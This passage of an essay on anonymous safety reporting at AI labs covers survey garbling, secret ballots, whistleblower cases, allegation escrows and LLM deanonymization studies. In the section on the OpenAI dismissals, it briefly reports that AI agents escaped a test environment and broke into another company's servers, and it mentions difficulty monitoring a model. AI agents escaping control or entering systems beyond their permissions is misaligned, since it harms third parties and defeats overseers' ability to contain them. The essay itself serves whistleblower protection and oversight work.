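A + (1 − q)(B − L × K) ≥ 0

A is the satisfaction she gets from speaking up, and B is the good she expects a recorded concern to do. L is how likely she thinks a leak is, and K is the harm she would suffer from one, which grows with the manager's confidence that she meant to report. The factor (1 − q) accounts for the chance that the system would have recorded a concern for her even if she had kept quiet.

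Suppose A is 2, B is 3 and L is 50%, and K is 12 when the manager is certain. Without garbling, the total is 2 + 3 − 6 = −1, and the employee stays silent. With q at 20%, the manager's confidence falls to 36%, and whether she reports depends on whether he punishes less when he is less sure. If K falls in proportion, to about 4.3, the total becomes 2.7 and she reports. If he punishes everyone on the list regardless, K stays at 12, the total is −0.4, and she still stays silent.

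### Tests with students of the game and with garment workers

Participants in Chassang and Zehnder's experiments learned the reporting game by playing it. Hard garbling got more information from them than direct questions did. Some participants made false accusations, which slightly but persistently biased the estimates of how much each method helped.

Boudreau and colleagues then tried hard garbling at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer with more than 25,000 workers. Interviewers from a university institute phoned 2,245 workers from two of its factories, outside working hours. These workers had less than seven years of schooling on average, and about four in five were women. The interviewers asked each worker whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year.

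The researchers randomly assigned some workers to answer directly and others to hard garbling with q at 20%. Interviewers told the garbling group that the system would record at least one in every five answers as "yes", so nobody who said "yes" would be the only one. Some workers in each group also had a friendly chat with the interviewer first, or skipped the questions that identified their team and supervisor. The study used nine combinations of these conditions.

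| Type of harassment | Reported under the standard direct survey | Increase from hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

These increases are in the estimated number of people who meant to say "yes", after correcting for false reports. The relative increases look large partly because the starting rates are low. About 400 workers took the standard direct survey, so 1.5% is about six people. The increases in percentage points are a better guide, but they are also uncertain. For physical harassment, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 6.8 points.

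Neither the friendly chat nor leaving out the team questions had a clear effect on its own. They showed signs of helping when combined with garbling, which would make sense because garbling reassures only people who trust the interviewer to do it.

Some of the extra reports could have come from workers who were confused. The interviewers asked two questions to check that workers had understood the garbling, and 8.8% got at least one wrong. When the researchers treated those workers as having reported no harassment, the increases shrank to between 3.6 and 3.8 points but remained statistically significant.

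A more serious problem is that workers heard in the garbling script that the system was "set up so that it's safe to report an issue", and this reassurance alone might have encouraged them to report. The researchers doubt it, because both groups had already heard strong promises of confidentiality, and garbling did not change responses to a placebo question that everyone answered directly.

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) planned a larger trial to settle the matter. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, they report that they had already repeated the main result in a community survey and a pilot. The trial will cover 5,377 workers and make the assurances in the two scripts as similar as possible. It will also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, which the researchers can check against newspaper reports to see whether garbling leads people to report things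 that didn't happen.

The new trial compares garbling rates of 1% and 20%. If workers weigh the odds, the higher rate should produce more reports. If 1% works just as well, workers may value even slight deniability, or may not follow the probabilities. The 1% rate would suit the people reading the results, because it would create about two false concerns in the group of 200 instead of 36. But a manager with a leaked file could then be 92% sure that a recorded concern was real.

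None of this shows that garbling prevents retaliation. The first experiment measured what workers were willing to say, and any leak was hypothetical. The interviewer also heard each worker's true answer, so workers still had to trust one person completely.

Garbled records can still reveal patterns within teams. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who would report sexual harassment. Only 8% of those teams had a second such worker. A company that waited for two complaints before acting would have missed most of the cases.

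### Garbling at an AI lab

Garbling is less useful when only the total count is released. If nobody can read the individual answers, the false concerns it adds protect staff only if the encryption fails, and they make the count less accurate. Garbling is more useful if a survey firm holds readable answers or if the lab wants to keep records by team.

A lab could add random reports to an encrypted ballot by having a server replace 400 ciphertexts, picked by lottery, with fresh encryptions of 1 and disguise the rest again. The server wouldn't need to read any of them, because a real concern is already a 1 and would stay a 1 if replaced. But staff could no longer find their own unchanged ballots in the final list, so the server would have to prove that it had replaced exactly 400. It would also have to destroy the list of lottery picks, because anyone who had that list and the recorded answers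 would know that every concern from a person outside the 400 was real.

Technically expert staff would find such weaknesses quickly. They would also understand the odds better than most survey respondents, which should help a well-designed system and hurt a carelessly designed one. Repeating a question creates one such weakness. Suppose the lab asks the group of 200 the same question before three releases, with fresh garbling each time, and nobody changes their mind. The system records a person with a real concern as an objector all three times, but there is only a 0.8% chance that it does this to someone without one. If all three files leak, a manager's confidence that a person listed in every file has a real concern rises from 36% after the first file to 74% after the second and 93% after the third. The lab could prevent this by keeping the same lottery picks, but then the same innocent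 people would appear as objectors at every release.

Small teams get little protection. If only one of the five evaluators reports a concern and the system garbles each answer separately, there is a 41% chance (0.8⁴) that her four colleagues' answers all stay unchanged, leaving hers as the only concern on record. If all five report concerns, garbling changes nothing. Protection also depends on what the manager already suspects. If he thinks each evaluator has a 70% chance of objecting, a recorded concern raises that to 92%.

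Garbling also clears everyone whose record is marked "no concern", because the system never records a real concern that way, so hard garbling does not give individual records differential privacy. Across the whole lab, a leaked file would clear about 1,570 people and leave about 430 under suspicion, 37 of them with real concerns. Average suspicion of those 430 would be 8.6%, up from 1.85% for all staff before the leak.

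The other 393 can fairly complain, because they told their employer that the evidence was good enough and the file records the opposite. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 plan that a higher garbling rate makes a leak more likely to expose such workers to retaliation. In their first study, they found no sign that garbling harmed workers' mental health or job satisfaction two weeks later, but that is little evidence of what would happen after a real leak. A lab should at least tell staff about this risk before they answer, and it should store the garbling rate with the file so that no later reader assumes every record is the worker's actual answer.

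A decision-maker who wants to ignore the concerns can also exploit the noise. He could truthfully say that any given recorded concern is 91% likely to be false. How strongly the total shows that some concerns are real depends on how the system adds the noise. If it garbles each answer separately, a lab with no real concerns would still record 430 or more about 5% of the time. If a lottery picks exactly 400 people, at least 30 of 430 recorded concerns must be real.

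The difference matters even more when only the evaluators object. The estimate of five concerns would have a standard error of about one with the lottery but 22 with separate garbling, which would make the best-informed warning in the company impossible to distinguish from random noise.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel's argument suggests adding noise to the board's actions too. The lab could order an independent review whenever the tally passes its threshold, and also for one release in five, chosen at random. A review would then no longer prove that somebody had objected. This would be most useful when a concern is about a single project and only a few people could have raised it. Random reviews cost more than changing rows in a file, but they don't attribute a false opinion to anyone.

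## Retaliation that hidden reports do not prevent

A lab can hide who reported a concern and still punish people for the result. Encryption keeps a manager from reading an evaluator's answer, and hard garbling makes a leaked answer weaker evidence of what she reported. But the manager can still act on a guess, penalise her whole team, or pressure her before she answers.

### Punishing people without identifying them

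Suppose the example lab's ballot produces five concerns from 2,000 staff, and management assumes that all five came from the evaluation team. Management can't prove that any particular member reported a concern, but it could still retaliate against the whole team. It could stop inviting the team to release meetings, hand some of the team's tests to a contractor, or split its members between two other departments.

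Retaliation against a team is hard to recognise because the steps involved could each have an innocent explanation. According to AIWI, OpenAI disbanded two dedicated safety teams in under two years. A company might do that to get rid of critics or to place safety staff with the engineers they advise, and outsiders would see the same reorganisation either way.

The director in Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model limits retaliation because it would mean losing useful staff. A manager who thinks the whole evaluation team is a nuisance won't have that reason to hold back.

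Management can also restrict who sees the evidence, which punishes the team and distorts later ballots. Suppose 60 people can read the full test results before a release in March, and 12 report a concern. Before the June release, only 15 people can read them, and the same proportion object. The tally falls from 12 to 3, although the test results are no more reassuring. An outside auditor could catch this by recording how many people had access before each ballot.

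Management can threaten all staff without suspecting anyone in particular. Suppose the lab has promised to delay the release at 20 concerns, and the chief executive warns that a delay would cost every employee a $20,000 bonus. One evaluator's "no" matters only if it brings the tally to exactly 20. If she thinks there is a 1% chance of that, the expected cost to her is $200, which is unlikely to silence her. But the expected cost to all 2,000 staff is $400,000, and she may hesitate to impose that on her colleagues. Staff who own company shares could face the same dilemma without any threat from management.

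### The OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's investigation. On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed both men and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team.

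OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. In a statement on 9 October, quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

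The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published on 8 October. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Their individual accounts differ:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
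- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. The letter says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. In an opinion piece critical of OpenAI, Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, quotes him as saying that the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
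- Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

All three denied leaking information to *The Information*, which had published an article on 1 September about the difficulty of monitoring OpenAI's Astra model. They also warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. They argued that if someone could be fired in October for conduct that was normal in September, nobody at the company could tell what was allowed.

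Outsiders can't settle this dispute from what the two sides have published. OpenAI has not said which rule each person broke, and the researchers naturally describe their own conduct favourably. But even if the dismissals were justified, they could frighten staff, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong may avoid anything similar, including permitted work with outside evaluators.

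A count-only system would not have protected the three. Their managers knew who they were and what they worked on, and METR could not have investigated a break-in from a tally. The dispute is about how they handled information and dealt with outsiders, and answering a safety question in secret would not have changed that. OpenAI alleges misconduct, which a secret ballot would not have excused, while by their own account OpenAI punished them for collaborating openly.

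A ballot might have helped test the claim about fear. Suppose an outside body had asked all OpenAI staff in September, "Could you raise a safety concern without risking your job?" and repeated the question in late October. A rise in "no" answers from 5% to 25% would have been good evidence of a chilling effect. No change would have been weaker evidence against one, because staff who had become afraid of their employer might also distrust the ballot.

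### What happened to earlier whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026), Ethan Beri of Oxford University and Mauricio Baker of RAND, a research organisation, looked for patterns in older cases. They drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower group. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker took the facts from interviews, news reports and academic work, usually spending 90 to 180 minutes on each case.

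| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Suffered retaliation of any kind | 57–67% |
| Suffered harassment | 27–37% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Benefited in their career | 17–30% |

The figures are ranges because some information is missing. At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, or 20 if it also happened in every case where the sources were unclear.

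Only four people sought anonymity, and all four got it at first. Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks, and Reality Winner, who leaked to the news site The Intercept, later lost it. Four cases are far too few to show whether anonymity prevents retaliation.

The sample also includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower got the information out. Beri and Baker expect this to make anonymous reporting look rarer than it is, because journalists and readers like a story about a named person. The sample may also exaggerate how common retaliation is, since a dismissal makes a case more newsworthy. The lists leave out people who reported a problem quietly and kept their jobs, and people too frightened to report one.

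At least 43% of the whistleblowers feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on their reports. A secret ballot could ease the fear, but it would not reduce the doubt unless the lab had committed to act on the result.

AIWI has compiled a more recent set of cases from AI and large technology companies. It used public sources to review more than 70 cases and published 22. Six involve named whistleblowers, and the other 16 involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI invited the named people to comment on their entries but did not ask the companies to confirm the facts.

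The six named whistleblowers fared very differently. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares, 85% of his family's wealth, by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. Google pushed out Timnit Gebru after executives blocked publication of her research on AI risks. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla, which then put him under surveillance. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but is still unemployed. Three of the six went on to found organisations, and one still works for the company they criticised.

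AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure is now "far outpacing" named disclosure. That may be true, but the six named cases developed over several years, and AIWI selected which ones to publish. The review also can't show whether anonymity protected the 16 people who stayed anonymous, because nobody can follow their careers without knowing their names.

One of the anonymous cases shows how an employer can narrow down its suspects. Insiders reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff Slack messages, email and documents. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the leaked information.

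A published tally of 37 would give such a tool little to match. But management could use the same tool to find everyone who had complained about the safety tests in the week before the ballot. The list might include people who voted "yes" and miss some who voted "no", but anyone on it could still face retaliation.

### Pressure before the vote

Union elections are the closest workplace parallel to a safety ballot, because employees vote in secret on a question where their employer usually wants a particular answer. In Canada, a union that wants to represent a workplace first collects signed membership cards. Under card check, the union wins automatically if enough people sign, typically 50% to 55% of the staff. Under a compulsory vote, the cards only lead to a secret ballot, which the union must win.

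British Columbia switched from card checks to compulsory votes for union certification in 1984 and back in 1993, so researchers can compare the two systems in the same province. *Union Certification Success under Voting versus Card-Check Procedures* (Riddell, 2004) used data on more than 6,500 private-sector cases. The unions' success rate fell by an average of 19 percentage points under compulsory votes and recovered by about the same amount when card checks returned.

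Johnson (2001), in *Card Check or Mandatory Representation Vote*, found a smaller drop across nine provinces from 1978 to 1996. Compulsory votes lowered the success rate by about 9 percentage points, and the average rate over the period was 69%. She controlled for lasting differences between provinces and for gradual trends in each, such as declining public support for unions.

Johnson offers two explanations, which have very different implications for an AI lab. One is that a vote gives the employer time to campaign, whereas with cards a union can sign people up before management knows about it. The other is that cards exaggerate support, because it is hard to refuse a colleague who asks for a signature in person. If that explained the whole drop, secret voting would only have measured support more accurately.

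Employer pressure seems to explain at least part of it. Riddell found that management opposition was twice as effective under votes as under cards. Riddell's earlier study of British Columbia's voting system, *Union suppression and certification success* (2001), also found employers' tactics highly effective. Neither finding rules out pressure from colleagues as well.

The Labour Relations Code Review Panel (2018), which the government appointed to review the province's labour law, observed that employers can fire staff or close the business, and that serious interference can turn the ballot question into "do you want to keep your job?" The panel cited research estimating that unlawful dismissals during a union campaign reduced the success rate by 31%, and coercion of groups by 19%. An employer can use either tactic without knowing how anyone voted, because firing one organiser warns everyone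 else.

An employer can also find out people's views before they vote. *Neither Free Nor Fair* (2014), a report by the American pro-union group Jobs With Justice, argues that the US system forces workers to reveal their preferences long before they reach the voting booth. American employers had long been able to make staff attend anti-union meetings, until the national labour board banned the practice in late 2024. In *Employers Look to Address 'Captive Audience' Again* (2025), Bloomberg Law expected a later board to reverse the decision.

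The same thing could happen at the lab without anyone breaking a rule. A week before the ballot, the head of research meets each evaluator alone and asks whether she is comfortable with the safety evidence. She can admit her doubts, lie, or give a vague answer that he will probably take as doubt. The ballot will hide her vote, but he will already have formed his opinion of her.

The majority of the British Columbia panel wanted to keep secret votes but hold them sooner than the existing limit of 10 days after a union applied. It also wanted the labour board to have more freedom to recognise a union without a successful vote when an employer had interfered unlawfully, because a second vote was unlikely to undo the fear caused by the interference. The dissenting member, Sandra Banister, wanted to bring back recognition through signed cards, arguing that any delay before a vote gives employers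 an opportunity to interfere.

The province brought back cards in 2022 for unions that could show support from at least 55% of employees, according to Stikeman Elliott's *Check-in on Card Check*. The Maple's *Card Check Union Certification in B.C. Has Been a Major Success* reports that unions filed more applications the next year than in any year since 2001 except 2004, when many had to recertify. That shows unions like the card system, but not which system measures workers' views more accurately.

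A lab could borrow from the majority's approach. It could announce and open the ballot on the same day, and keep voting open over a weekend so that staff could vote at home. It could also forbid managers from asking staff how they planned to vote. If an outside body found that managers had interfered, the lab could treat the threshold as reached and delay the release. Managers would then have much less to gain from interfering. The outside body would need real evidence, though, because an employee who wanted a delay could make a false complaint.

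These measures would work less well if the lab held a ballot before every release, because managers would always know that another ballot was coming and could apply pressure throughout the year.

### Proving retaliation after a secret report

An employee who suffers retaliation can sometimes win compensation or get her job back, but secrecy makes her case harder to prove. In the US, she generally has to show that her employer knew she had reported a concern and punished her because of it. Under some laws, she can show that the employer suspected she had reported it, rather than knew. One example is the rules under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies.

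Suppose Ana, an evaluator, has doubts about a release in March and loses her job in April. If she had sent her director a signed memo, it would show what she reported and when he received it, and the short gap before her dismissal would support a claim of retaliation. If she had expressed her doubts in a secret ballot instead, the company could truthfully say it never knew how she voted. The timing would prove little, because 1,999 other people were eligible to vote in the same week.

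A receipt would prove that Ana answered "no", but not that her director knew. With a receipt-free ballot, she could not prove her answer either. She would need other evidence of what he believed, such as a message in which he told a colleague that the "no" was probably hers.

Answering "no" when asked whether the evidence is good enough may also be too vague to qualify for legal protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress, would cover employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and a "no" doesn't identify a particular danger.

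But Ana may not be giving up much, because retaliation is hard to prove even when everyone knows who objected. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The paper says almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation.

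The lab could avoid the question of who knew what by protecting everyone who might have reported. For example, it could promise not to dismiss anyone with access to the test results, or cut that access, for six months after each ballot unless an outside trustee approved. Ana could then challenge her dismissal without proving how she had voted or what her director suspected. The promise would also cover people who had answered "yes". It would offer little protection unless staff could enforce it in court.

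### Reporting under one's own name

Some employees may be safer reporting openly if the law protects them well. Beri and Baker note that going public makes any later retaliation easier to see, which may deter it. Publicity seems to have helped Kokotajlo, since Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI backed down over his shares in the face of media coverage.

The argument for signing a report is strongest for people whose views management can already guess. If five concerns come in and the evaluation team is the obvious source, Ana, who works on that team, falls under suspicion whether or not she signs. Anonymity would leave her with most of the risk but without the evidence she needs for a legal claim. Signing would also let her explain which test failed and answer questions about it.

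Open reporting also suits people whose work depends on talking to outsiders, as Korbak's did. Anonymity does not help them, but clear rules might. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations. If these rules were written down, an employee could check a document against them before sharing it, and the company would find it harder to punish her for conduct it had allowed.

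Even good laws leave whistleblowers to bear much of the harm that follows a report. Krupski won in court but can't find work. An engineer with savings and three job offers can rely on a lawsuit that might take years, but a colleague who needs next month's salary may reasonably prefer a secret ballot, even if it weakens any later legal claim.

If the lab offered both, Ana could answer the ballot in secret and also send a signed memo. A tally of 37 would show her director that she was not the only one with doubts. But people who sign can expose those who don't. Suppose the tally is 5 and four of the five evaluators send signed memos saying they voted "no". Management will look for the fifth objector and will first suspect the evaluator who didn't sign.

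## Passing on the substance of a concern

A tally of 37 worried people doesn't show what they are worried about, and an evaluator who has seen a falsified test result counts as only one of them. To act on her concern, the lab has to learn which result is wrong, but the more detail she gives, the fewer people could have been the source.

### Choosing a reason from a list

The lab could add a menu of reasons to the ballot. An employee who answers "no" would also pick a reason, such as "a test was badly designed", "the team skipped a test" or "a result is missing from the safety report". The trustees can total each reason under encryption, just as they total the answers, and employees don't have to write anything. If 20 of the 37 people say the team skipped a test, the board has a specific claim to check.

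Each extra question divides the 37 concerns into smaller groups. Suppose the form offers six reasons, then three levels of severity, then four parts of the model. If people's choices fall evenly at random, the results look like this:

| What the form asks | Possible combinations | Average concerns in each | Concerns likely to be the only one of their kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | 6 | 6.2 | Almost none |
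| Reason and severity | 18 | 2.1 | About 5 |
| Reason, severity and part of the model | 72 | 0.5 | About 22 |

A single concern has no name on it, but a manager who has heard Ana complain about a serious gap in one set of tests can look for the combination of answers that matches her complaint. He could also tell each evaluator to give a different combination and then check which ones appear, as vote buyers did in Sicily. The lab can prevent most of this by publishing only a separate total for each question.

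Even on a short list, some reasons could help identify the person who chose them, as answers to narrow questions could, because only a few people could plausibly choose them. Broad reasons are safer but give the least information, and a list only covers problems that its author thought of.

### Sealing a report until another one matches it

An evaluator might describe a problem in full if she knew she wouldn't be the only one reporting it. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way to give people that assurance. In an escrow, someone with an allegation deposits it with an intermediary, who keeps it sealed until a stated condition is met. In the paper's main example, sexual harassment, the condition is that one or two other people accuse the same person. The intermediary then sends all the allegations to the authorities together.

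The first person to accuse a powerful colleague usually has only her own word and faces his response alone. With an escrow, she knows that her report will be released only alongside others. Accusers don't know whether anyone has deposited a report before them, so if three people describe the same behaviour, investigators have less reason to suspect that two of them copied the first.

The drawback is that some reports are never matched and so stay sealed. Some of the people who filed them would have complained openly if the escrow hadn't offered an easier option. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want depositors to remain free to report on their own at any time. They conclude that escrows are most likely to help when people underreport true allegations and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing.

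They include whistleblowing among the possible uses. One of their examples of retaliation is "freeway therapy", the Los Angeles Police Department's former practice of transferring officers who reported misconduct so that they had very long commutes.

### How Callisto opens two reports at once

The nonprofit Callisto built an escrow for reports of sexual assault at American universities. By 2018 it covered 13 universities and more than 100,000 students. According to WGBH's *a tech based tool to address campus sexual assault* (2017), about half of those who logged in wrote a record of what had happened, 20% made a formal report and 30% chose to wait for a match.

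The first version of Callisto required users to trust it with their reports. In *Callisto*, Rajan, Qin and colleagues (2018) describe a redesign that keeps reports unreadable, even to Callisto's staff. It relies on secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares that are useless until someone has enough of them. When two shares are enough, each share is a point on a straight line, and the secret is the point where that line crosses the vertical axis.

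Suppose the secret is 7 and the slope of the line is 3. As in the earlier examples, the arithmetic keeps only remainders, this time after dividing by 11:

share = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

One reporter has x = 1 and gets the share 10. Another has x = 2 and gets the share 2, the remainder when 13 is divided by 11. Anyone who has both shares can work out the line. From x = 1 to x = 2, the share changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. The secret is the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7.

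Either share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Someone with only the 10 knows that the secret plus the slope leaves 10, so the secret could be 7 with a slope of 3, 4 with a slope of 6, or 0 with a slope of 10. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits, so the share doesn't make any of them more likely. The same is true of the 2. For example, a secret of 4 fits it with a slope of 10, because 4 + 20 = 24, which leaves 2.

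Usually one person draws the line and hands out the shares. Callisto's users have never met, so their devices have to arrive at the same line separately:

1. A user enters something that uniquely identifies the person she is accusing, such as a phone number or social media account. Her device and Callisto's key servers turn it into a scrambled value, using a secret key that only the servers hold. The servers don't learn whom she is accusing.
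2. Her device uses the scrambled value to calculate the slope, the secret and a matching tag. Anyone else who enters the same phone number gets the same three numbers.
3. The device calculates her share, using an x that depends on her account. If she reports the same person twice, she gets the same share again, so she can't open her own report by repeating it.
4. It encrypts her report so that opening it requires the secret, and encrypts her share so that only an outside lawyer can read it. It uploads both with the tag.
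5. When two tags match, the lawyer decrypts the two shares, works out the secret and opens both reports.

The servers' key prevents the attack used against scrambled email addresses, in which someone scrambles a whole list of addresses and looks for matches. Callisto splits the key between two servers with different administrators and limits how many requests they answer.

Callisto chose lawyers for the last step because attorney-client privilege protects what they read against subpoenas. When there is a match, nothing goes to the police or the university. According to Callisto, a counsellor reviews the match and then contacts each person individually, and those people decide what to do.

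### Designs that spread the trust

*Cryptography for #MeToo* (Kuykendall, Krawczyk and Rabin, 2019) describes three weaknesses in Callisto's design. A malicious user could submit extra reports under made-up identities to force a real report open. A user working with whoever runs the database could look up the tag for a name and count the reports against that person. Users also have to log in to file a report, which reveals the time of filing to the key servers. At the lab, a log showing that Ana filed something an hour after arguing with her director about a test might be enough to identify her.

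Kuykendall and colleagues designed an alternative called WhoToo, which they compare to a system of sealed envelopes. Each envelope has the accused person's name on the outside and the accuser's inside. A trusted clerk sorts the envelopes into piles by the accused person's name and opens a pile when it reaches, say, three. WhoToo replaces the clerk with several servers that sort them under encryption, so the servers can't read the outside of the envelopes either. The names stay secret if no more than a set number of servers are corrupt, such as two out of five. Users also have to trust the authority that checks their identity when they register. Kuykendall's team estimated that WhoToo would be fast enough for real use, but didn't report a trial.

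In WhoToo, every report needs the same number of matches. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) lets each person choose the number. Suppose three people accuse the same manager. One wants a group of at least two, another at least three, and the last at least five. No report opens, because without the person who wants five there are only two people, too few for the one who wants three. If a fourth person joins and also chooses three, the reports open together, except the one from the person who wants five. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing her own employer might want a group of 50.

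Arun and colleagues built and timed a prototype of a system that protects reports as long as a majority of its servers are honest. The servers also file dummy reports at random times to hide the real ones, and users register long before they need to report anything, perhaps when they join a company. Other researchers have since found attacks on the design that could leak private information.

Rajan and colleagues doubted that people would trust a group of servers for which no single organisation is clearly accountable. They also objected that the registrar learns from registration who is likely to use the service. A lab could solve the second problem by enrolling all 2,000 staff on their first day, but it would still have to persuade them to trust the servers.

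None of these designs can prevent someone from filing false reports to find out whether real ones exist. If reports open in groups of three, a director who suspects somebody has accused him can ask two friends to accuse him as well. If the group opens, he knows there was a real report. Both newer systems would then reveal the friends' names to the investigator, which should discourage them but doesn't make the trick impossible. Something similar already happens at Callisto. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) report that assailants often enter their own social media accounts, so the lawyer has to check that each report is genuine before going further.

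### Why matching suits some AI concerns better than others

Callisto's approach depends on repeat offenders. Its designers cite an estimate that repeat offenders commit 90% of sexual assaults at American colleges, averaging six each. But most reports aren't matched. In Harris (2023), *Interview with Tracy DeTomasi (Callisto)*, Callisto's chief executive put the match rate in its pilot at about 15%. Dordulian's *Callisto*, a law firm's marketing page that gives no source for its figure, puts it at about 1 in 40.

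Some misconduct at an AI lab would fit this pattern. A research director who presses one evaluator to soften her findings may well press others, and each of them could name him. A flawed evaluation is different because perhaps only one person will ever notice the flaw.

Suppose each of the five evaluators has a 20% chance of spotting a flaw and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is 67%, but the chance that at least two do is only 26%. The other 41% of the time, exactly one evaluator reports, and the lab never sees that correct warning because the escrow stays closed. The escrow could still be worthwhile if people are very afraid to report alone. If fear cut each evaluator's chance of reporting openly to 5%, the lab would receive at least one open report 23% of the time, slightly less often than the escrow would open. In this example, the escrow has to more than triple each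 evaluator's chance of reporting to warn the lab as often as open reporting would.

A match may also come too late. In an account Callisto published, one user's match came within months, soon enough to bring a complaint. But if the lab plans to release a model on Friday, a second report three weeks later can't help stop the release. Ana could instruct the escrow to open her report two days before the release even without a match, but she would then be reporting alone, which she wanted to avoid.

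The lab would also have to decide what counts as a match. Exact comparison works for phone numbers, but it wouldn't connect an evaluator who writes that the model had seen the test questions in training with another who writes that its scores look too good, even though they may be describing the same flaw. Numbering every test and matching on that number would help. Matching on something as broad as "this release" would open nearly every report. Ayres and Unkovic discuss a related problem with harassment reports. If an escrow pairs a minor complaint with a very serious one, the person who made the serious one is effectively making it alone.

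Large thresholds don't work for specialist knowledge either. Requiring 50 matches before a report opens hides its author among many others, but if only five people have seen the test, the report will never open.

### A mailbox that works both ways

An investigator who receives a single report usually needs to ask about it, and an anonymous mailbox lets the reporter answer without giving a name. When Ana submits her report, the system gives her a long random passphrase and stores the report under it. The investigator leaves a question, such as "Which version of the test did the team run?" A day later Ana logs in with the passphrase from her own phone, using Tor, and answers. She could use one of the anonymous credentials described earlier to show that she is on the staff.

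This suits a flaw that only one person has seen, because it doesn't need a second reporter. If Ana later claims retaliation, she could also use the passphrase to prove what she reported and when, which a secret vote wouldn't let her do. But because the passphrase proves what she reported, her manager could demand it from her.

Each of Ana's answers reveals something about who she is. If each yes-or-no answer halves the number of people who fit, eleven are enough to single out one person among 2,000, and three are enough among five evaluators. The investigator should therefore ask about the test and avoid questions about Ana, such as whether she attended a meeting. The timing of her replies could also identify her, for example if she only replies after 9 pm and goes silent during the week that one evaluator is on holiday.

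### How a written report gives its author away

Free text can identify its author through facts that few people know. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Swanson and colleagues tested how well AI agents with web search could exploit such facts. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI. An agent tried to identify 33 who had discussed their past research. It proposed names for 11, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, though they couldn't be certain.

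The researchers got firmer evidence from 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News whose profiles linked to their real identities. They removed the links and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of each person's posts. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than most anonymous people. But the agent had to search the whole web, while an employer would have only 2,000 people to consider and could search its own meeting notes.

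Writing style can also reveal who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave language models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access and no samples of anyone's writing. The texts included 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55% of the time.

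On a sample of 2,000 reviews, giving Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers raised its accuracy at identifying who wrote each review from 55% to 76%. It couldn't have scored more than 84%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list. An AI lab would have a shorter list, and many of its researchers write the same kind of technical prose as the reviewers.

The risk of being identified varies widely from person to person. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 how well it knew each reviewer. It named the right author for 76% of reviews by people it said it knew very well, and for none by people it said it didn't know. A junior evaluator who has published nothing may therefore be fairly safe from an outsider using a chatbot. But her employer could give the model years of her messages, which the study didn't test.

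The models' mistakes may not protect her much either. On recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when its stated confidence was 25% or higher. A manager could ignore guesses below that threshold and act on the rest.

Ana would also be wise to keep her report short. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of short stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000, although each group had only about 30 stories.

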